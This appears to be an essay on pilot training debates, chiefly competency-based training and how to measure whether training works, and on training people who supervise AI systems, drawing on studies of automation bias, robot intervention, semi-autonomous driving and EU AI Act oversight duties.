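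AVweb's *Embry-Riddle Doing $1 Million Pilot Skills Study* reports an FAA grant to Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, to develop better training and a reliable way to assess both flying and thinking skills. Researchers there argue that existing schemes, including competency-based training and assessment (CBTA), can leave it unclear what a pilot should do. Their FAA-funded alternative lists specific actions and strategies. AFM's *Embry-Riddle tests new nontechnical pilot training framework with US airlines* reports that they tried it in two airlines' existing simulator lessons, and instructors could identify and assess the actions consistently. Further validation and a live trial are still to come.

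### The dispute over competency-based training

ICAO, Boeing and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, all support CBTA, arguing that modern aircraft can fail in too many ways for pilots to practise each one. IATA also objects that instructors learn little from fixed tasks about how a pilot would respond to a complex emergency. Miller thinks the competencies also improve debriefs, because an instructor can tell a pilot that the problem was crew communication instead of saying only that the take-off went badly.

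These are good reasons to try CBTA, but they aren't evidence that it works better. Boeing also points out that human error was the main cause of about 80% of recent accidents, a figure that would support any other training method equally well.

The United States and IFALPA told ICAO that no trial had compared CBTA with conventional training, and no data showed it to be as good or better. They contrasted this with the multi-crew licence, for which ICAO had prepared a risk and safety report and a programme to check the results. They also criticised CBTA's framework for not distinguishing what is desirable from what an instructor can observe.

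They proposed keeping the current minimum training hours and running CBTA alongside conventional training, extending it in steps as data came in. They were wary of industry groups that promote CBTA and suggest it could reduce training hours, and they wanted to keep people with conflicts of interest off ICAO's expert panels. Boeing has a commercial interest in CBTA because it uses the method to help train pilots at about 60 customers.

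The FAA's research advisory committee (REDAC) also worries about unintended harm, and in November 2023 it asked the agency to study CBTA. REDAC's *Guidance on the FY 2026 Research and Development Portfolio* (2023) warned that airlines might adopt concepts, "such as the competency of knowledge", that damage how pilots develop critical knowledge and skills. The committee did not explain how this would happen, but an instructor who grades "application of knowledge" in general might miss that a pilot doesn't understand a particular system. The FAA accepted the recommendation and told FlightGlobal that it intended to begin the review in 2026.

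The Americans have given the idea some support. The FAA and IFALPA contributed to ICAO's 2013 manual, and at ICAO's 2019 Assembly the United States joined Canada and Singapore in asking for freedom to adopt competency-based or evidence-based methods. IFALPA's *Competency Based Training and Assessment* (2018) called CBTA a reasonable alternative if airlines and regulators develop, implement and maintain it properly. The US pilots' union ALPA, a member of IFALPA, declined to comment to FlightGlobal.

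The FAA also has a rival scheme, the voluntary Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), which since 1990 has let airlines adapt their training if they use data to improve it. *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*, from the trade publisher Halldale, argues that AQP comes from a different tradition of defining competency, and credits it with pioneering the assessment of teamwork during a full simulated flight. A June 2026 Halldale article, *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands*, described ICAO's framework as more prescriptive than AQP about competencies but less strict about final assessments, data collection and reporting. The FAA said in the article that airlines could apply ICAO's framework on top of existing FAA requirements.

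ICAO has not changed its approach. *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 25* (2025) records that the Assembly's Technical Commission noted "global momentum" behind CBTA with the current competencies and sent the American paper to expert groups. The Assembly approved the commission's reports, according to *Outcomes of 42nd Session of Assembly*. New ICAO requirements are due to take effect in 2028.

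About three-quarters of national regulators allow some form of CBTA, according to FlightGlobal, but implementation is uneven. Of the 67 countries that answered ICAO's 2023 survey, 52% had not implemented it and only 10% had implemented more than half of the framework.

The United States is right that evidence for competency-based training and assessment (CBTA) is missing, and that is a good reason not to cut training hours yet. But airlines also adopted much of their conventional training without comparing it with anything, so the lack of trials doesn't suggest that the old method is better. Airlines that are switching to CBTA anyway could settle much of the argument by randomly choosing which pilots switch first and testing everyone on scenarios kept out of training.

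### Why safety records are not enough

Supporters of CBTA want airlines to judge training by what happens on real flights. In Halldale's *Beyond the Simulator*, managers from Lufthansa, IATA and the training company CAE recommend combining competency grades with observations of ordinary flights, recorded flight data and safety reports. These sources can show whether pilots fly more stable approaches or manage routine threats better. But CAE's Edward Sproul acknowledges that observers need standardising too, and that safety reports depend on how willing people are to report.

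Novel failures are too rare for this method. If crews meet a serious unfamiliar failure once in 50,000 flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would see ten a year. It would need more than 18 years to collect the 186 cases in the sample-size example, and by then it would have changed its aircraft and training.

### Programmes that only look good

Completion rates, pass scores and simulator hours don't show whether a pilot can handle an unfamiliar fault. Gilad Scherpf, who heads aviation training development at Lufthansa Group, told Halldale that these measures remain popular because they are easy to verify, they match the regulator's minimums, and airlines plan and pay for training by the hour.

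Trainees' satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether training works, because they can judge whether a session was clear and well run but not how they would have performed without it. Pilots liked the "Unload, Roll, Power" routine, for example, but that did not mean they would use it in full on a real flight.

Rising competency grades are also suspect if the graders taught the course. The instructors may be grading more generously, or the trainees may have learned to display the behaviours on the grading sheet without judging any better. For example, a pilot can delegate tasks aloud and recover well from interruptions while the aircraft slows towards a stall.

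If trainees learn the scenarios before the test, their results may improve during the testing period. Suppose an airline gives all its pilots the same training and assigns their test weeks at random, but 55% pass in the first week and 85% in the sixth. The pilots are probably telling each other what to expect, and the planner needs a new scenario.

A programme that everyone passes is the least likely to be questioned, because nobody has a reason to complain. But even if 20 out of 20 pilots pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. If everyone would have passed without the training, the test can't show that the training helped. The planner should make the scenarios harder until a fair number of competent pilots fail.

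## Training people who supervise AI systems

Engineers wrote the rules that MCAS followed, so a pilot who knew them could have predicted when it would push the nose down. Many systems that people now supervise are learned models, whose rules nobody wrote. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits the training examples. Such models draft medical reports, steer cars and guide robots, often with a person standing by to catch their mistakes.

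Varied practice, quick feedback and careful debriefs should help people who supervise AI systems too. But learned models fail in less predictable ways than a pump or an autopilot, and their errors can look like good work. An update can change which errors they make. The models can also produce more output than anyone has time to check.

### Failures without a wiring diagram

A trainee can use a plant diagram to trace how a weak pump makes a tank level fall, but a learned model has no equivalent that an operator could use. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that a neural network's many connected parameters make it hard for the remote operator of an autonomous ship to understand or predict what the ship will do.

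Operators can still trace failures outside the model. If they learn which sensors feed it and what its output controls, they can work out what a dirty camera might lead to. For failures inside the model, instructors need to replace the diagram with a record of the model's past errors and the evidence that exposed them.

People may not build a useful record of when an AI fails on their own. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. But errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though a failure on an easy task shows that difficulty is a poor guide to when the AI will fail.

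Teaching people about a system's past errors has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people learned descriptions of a language model's failure patterns and then tried to predict which questions it would get wrong. The teaching made their predictions more accurate in ten subjects and less accurate in four, perhaps because some descriptions were harder to apply. An instructor should therefore test each description on trainees and drop those that mislead them. The experiment did not test whether people could find an error in a finished answer.

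### Errors that look like good work

A false sentence in a report can be as well written as a true one. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Replacing the original answers, from 2024, with answers from three current models led to far fewer failures, but most were still invisible in this sense. Some of the silent users may have noticed the mistake without complaining, so the 79% figure does not measure how many errors people missed.

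Fluent wording may make people more likely to defer to an AI, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. People also defer to advice that contains no prose. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also reports a larger fall in the less experienced group, though its falls were much smaller, at 9.6% for radiography students and 4.3% for qualified radiographers.

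General lessons about AI leave much of this problem unsolved. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

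Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. A more hopeful report, Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), has the same weakness. The study it describes compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public, and cadets may differ from other people before any training, even if their demographics match. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a short lesson that did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT.

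Practice on specific cases looks more promising. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told immediately whether they had picked out the AI-written text were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback. Several people who got no feedback were consistently wrong, probably because nothing prompted them to abandon a bad strategy. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 intelligence analysts half an hour of training in telling real images from AI-generated ones. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they recognised more of the real images as real.

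Both experiments taught people to recognise what an AI had made, which is a different skill from finding mistakes in its work. No published trial seems to have trained professional reviewers on some of an AI's errors and then tested them on other kinds. The best evidence on whether such training carries over is still the Berlin experiment, in which students who had learned to catch missing alarms later followed a wrong diagnosis.

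### Rejecting bad advice and keeping the good

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows why a programme should measure how people perform both when the AI is wrong and when it is right. Non-experts judging art were right 51.2% of the time before they saw misleading advice and 34.0% afterwards. In a professional dermatology task, accuracy fell less, from 51.0% to 43.9%. But people who did better against misleading advice in the art task tended to do worse on the 19 trials in which the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them were probably just ignoring its advice.

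In another experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. An AI that is usually right offers many more chances to reject good advice than bad, so this result alone does not prove poor judgement. However, richer displays changed how often people followed the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

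Expertise in a task may not make someone better at supervising an AI that does it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems, and how good a team was at the quiz did not predict how well it used the help. One strong team relied on the AI too little, and one weak team relied on it too much. When an AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. An organisation should therefore test how well its specialists supervise the AI before assigning them that job.

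Changing what supervisors see can also help them judge AI output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is a useful gain without any extra training. But several models may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make it harder to catch.

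### When to take over from a robot

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examines how experience affects when people step in. Twenty-seven staff and students in Australia watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each system by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnels the robot would have explored.

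The 11 novices stepped in earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants gave it more time to recover. Their interventions led the robot to explore more than it did alone, while the novices' interventions made no reliable difference.

These comparisons are less certain than they look. The researchers analysed 108 runs from only 27 people as if each run came from a different person, and the experienced group was tiny. The researchers also grouped participants by self-reported experience.

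Confidence was again a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, although only 19 people gave ratings. Perhaps the intermediates had learned enough to see how a rescue could go wrong.

In the third tunnel system, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. Its one important mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short one it had not. Only a few people noticed, because the robot was still moving normally. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but a robot cannot ask for help with a mistake it does not detect.

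A training programme can copy the research method of running the simulation forward. In real work, a person who takes over never finds out whether the robot would have recovered on its own. In a simulator, the instructor can show what happens with and without the takeover. The exercises can mix robots that are stuck, robots that have only paused, and robots that are moving steadily in the wrong direction.

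### Drivers who relearn the car

Most drivers who supervise an AI driving system have no instructor. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Ten of the 17 named YouTube as a source of information about the system. Others learned from a spouse or by trial and error.

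Several drivers had worked out sensible habits. They used the system on roads where they knew it did well, and one sometimes switched it off to keep up his own driving skills. But they also described the limits of learning this way. One said the car handled familiar intersections the same way 98 times out of 100 and then did something different. Another admitted he had fallen asleep on the highway.

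A third said that after every software update he had to relearn what the car could and could not do before he trusted it again. An update to any learned model can change which cues are reliable. A road where the system used to hesitate may become safe, while another becomes dangerous. Experience with the old version may then be worse than none, because it makes people confident in situations where they shouldn't be.

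The interviews don't measure how common these experiences are or how safely the participants drove. The participants were mostly enthusiasts, and Tesla has changed the software many times since 2024. But the same problem arises with every update, and refresher training at fixed intervals won't be timed to address it. Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal (2025), in *Certified to Drive*, propose hands-on training and certification for drivers of such cars, with recertification every few years or after a significant update. They have not tested the idea, and frequent updates could make it expensive. A manufacturer could start by showing drivers short clips of situations the new version handles differently and asking when they would take over.

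### A backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's staff can respond remotely to a car's requests for guidance, while the car still does the driving. In an account published a few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for a response. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

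Nothing in that account suggests the staff answered badly. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer, so that together they handle 20 requests a minute, and 40 a minute arrive. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait another ten minutes. Training that makes everyone 10% faster shortens that wait to about eight minutes. Changing the software so that the cars ask half as often removes the backlog entirely. (These figures are invented, since Waymo's account did not include its own.)

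Training could help staff notice when many requests from cars have the same cause, which a person answering them one at a time may take a while to realise. Instructors can run scenarios in which a dozen seemingly unrelated requests come from a single power cut, and teach staff to report the pattern to someone who can instruct the whole fleet. Staff also need practice at choosing which car to help first, such as one blocking a fire engine.

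### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

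Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A tool that only drafts reports for a professional may not count as high-risk, depending on what it is for.

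Neither article specifies how long the training should last, what it should include, or whether anyone must test the result, and neither requires retraining after an update. An organisation could give its staff an hour's talk on automation bias and argue that they are now aware of it, but the doctors in Pakistan were still vulnerable to that bias after 20 hours of training. Regulators would do better to ask for evidence that overseers can find errors in the system they supervise.

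### A programme for one reviewer

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft reports on chest X-rays, and a radiologist has to approve each one. No trial has tested the following programme, and its figures are illustrative.

During training, the radiologist looks at the X-ray and notes the main findings before opening the AI's draft report. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians became more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Working in this order uses up some of the time the AI saves, so the hospital has to decide whether to require it for every report or only for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

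The instructor then collects errors that the model has made and sorts them by the evidence that exposes them.

| Error in the draft | What exposes it | How the programme uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a finding on the wrong side | The side marker on the X-ray | Taught |
| Leaves out a collapsed lung | The radiologist's own notes | Taught |
| Calls a shadow "unchanged" when it has grown | The patient's earlier X-rays | Taught |
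| Mentions an operation the patient never had | The medical record | Held out for testing |
| Reaches a conclusion that contradicts its findings | Comparing the two parts of the draft | Held out for testing |

For the known types, the radiologist first practises on drafts that the instructor has said are wrong, then on a mixture in which most drafts are sound. For each draft, the radiologist writes down the probability that it contains a serious error, and immediately learns whether it does.

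The test adds error types that were held out of training. Suppose the radiologist rejects 90% of drafts with known errors, 50% of drafts with new ones, and 5% of sound drafts. The *d′* score is about 2.9 for the known errors and 1.6 for the new ones. This radiologist has learned the known errors but is not checking the rest of the draft as carefully. The instructor can then teach the more general habit of finding evidence for every statement that could change the patient's treatment. The held-out errors are no longer new after the test, so the hospital needs fresh ones for the next test and for any live drafts it seeds with errors.

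The radiologist also writes some reports without the AI, partly to keep up a skill that may fade. The colonoscopy studies suggested such fading but did not settle the matter. Unaided reports can also show whether the radiologist has picked up the AI's mistakes. Vicente et al. (2025) had people classify simulated tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of case. When they later worked alone, they still made more errors on that type than people who had never had the AI. The hospital should therefore grade unaided reports against later scans or the judgement of radiologists who have not used the model, because colleagues who work with it every day may have picked up the same mistakes.

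Before each update, the hospital runs the new model on a fixed set of past X-rays with known diagnoses. If a certain error appears in none of the *n* drafts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the highest rate *p* that would produce no such errors at least one time in 20, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. With 600 X-rays, the limit is 0.5%, or one such error a day in a hospital that produces 200 drafts a day.

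Radiologists then practise on drafts from the new model, with extra cases of any error that has become more common. The instructor should point out which old signs of error no longer work. If the previous model tended to write vaguely when it was wrong, and the new one writes clearly even when it is wrong, a radiologist who relies on vagueness as a warning will miss more errors than before. Until each radiologist has passed a short test on the new version, a colleague can recheck a sample of their approvals. The hospital can do this only if it knows when the model changes, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice.

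The same programme would suit an engineer who reviews AI-written inspection reports on bridges, with photographs and measurements in place of X-rays.

### When the job is impossible

Critics of human oversight object that training cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of time, information or authority. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human review of government decisions can turn into "procedural theater", in which officials approve what they have no realistic chance to question. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* adds that the person who approved the decision may then take the blame for the whole system's failure. It cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

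The objection is correct about many jobs. If a radiologist needs three minutes to check a draft properly, an eight-hour shift without breaks has room for 160. If the hospital sends 200, some will not get a proper check, however well it trains the radiologist. Training also does not solve the problem when a reviewer cannot see the original X-ray or needs a manager's permission to reject a draft. The hospital should fix these problems before it spends money on a course.

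But some errors will reach a person even in a well-designed job, because a model cannot flag a mistake it does not detect. Catching them depends partly on the reviewer's skill. Spatola also recommends training people in how decisions are made, as well as testing whether reviewers still notice failures after long exposure to the system.

Such a test can also show that people don't have enough time to do the job well. The hospital can give its radiologists two comparable sets of drafts, one with no time limit and one at the normal pace of work. If they catch 90% of the errors in the first set and 50% in the second, they already have the skill, and the hospital needs more radiologists or fewer drafts.
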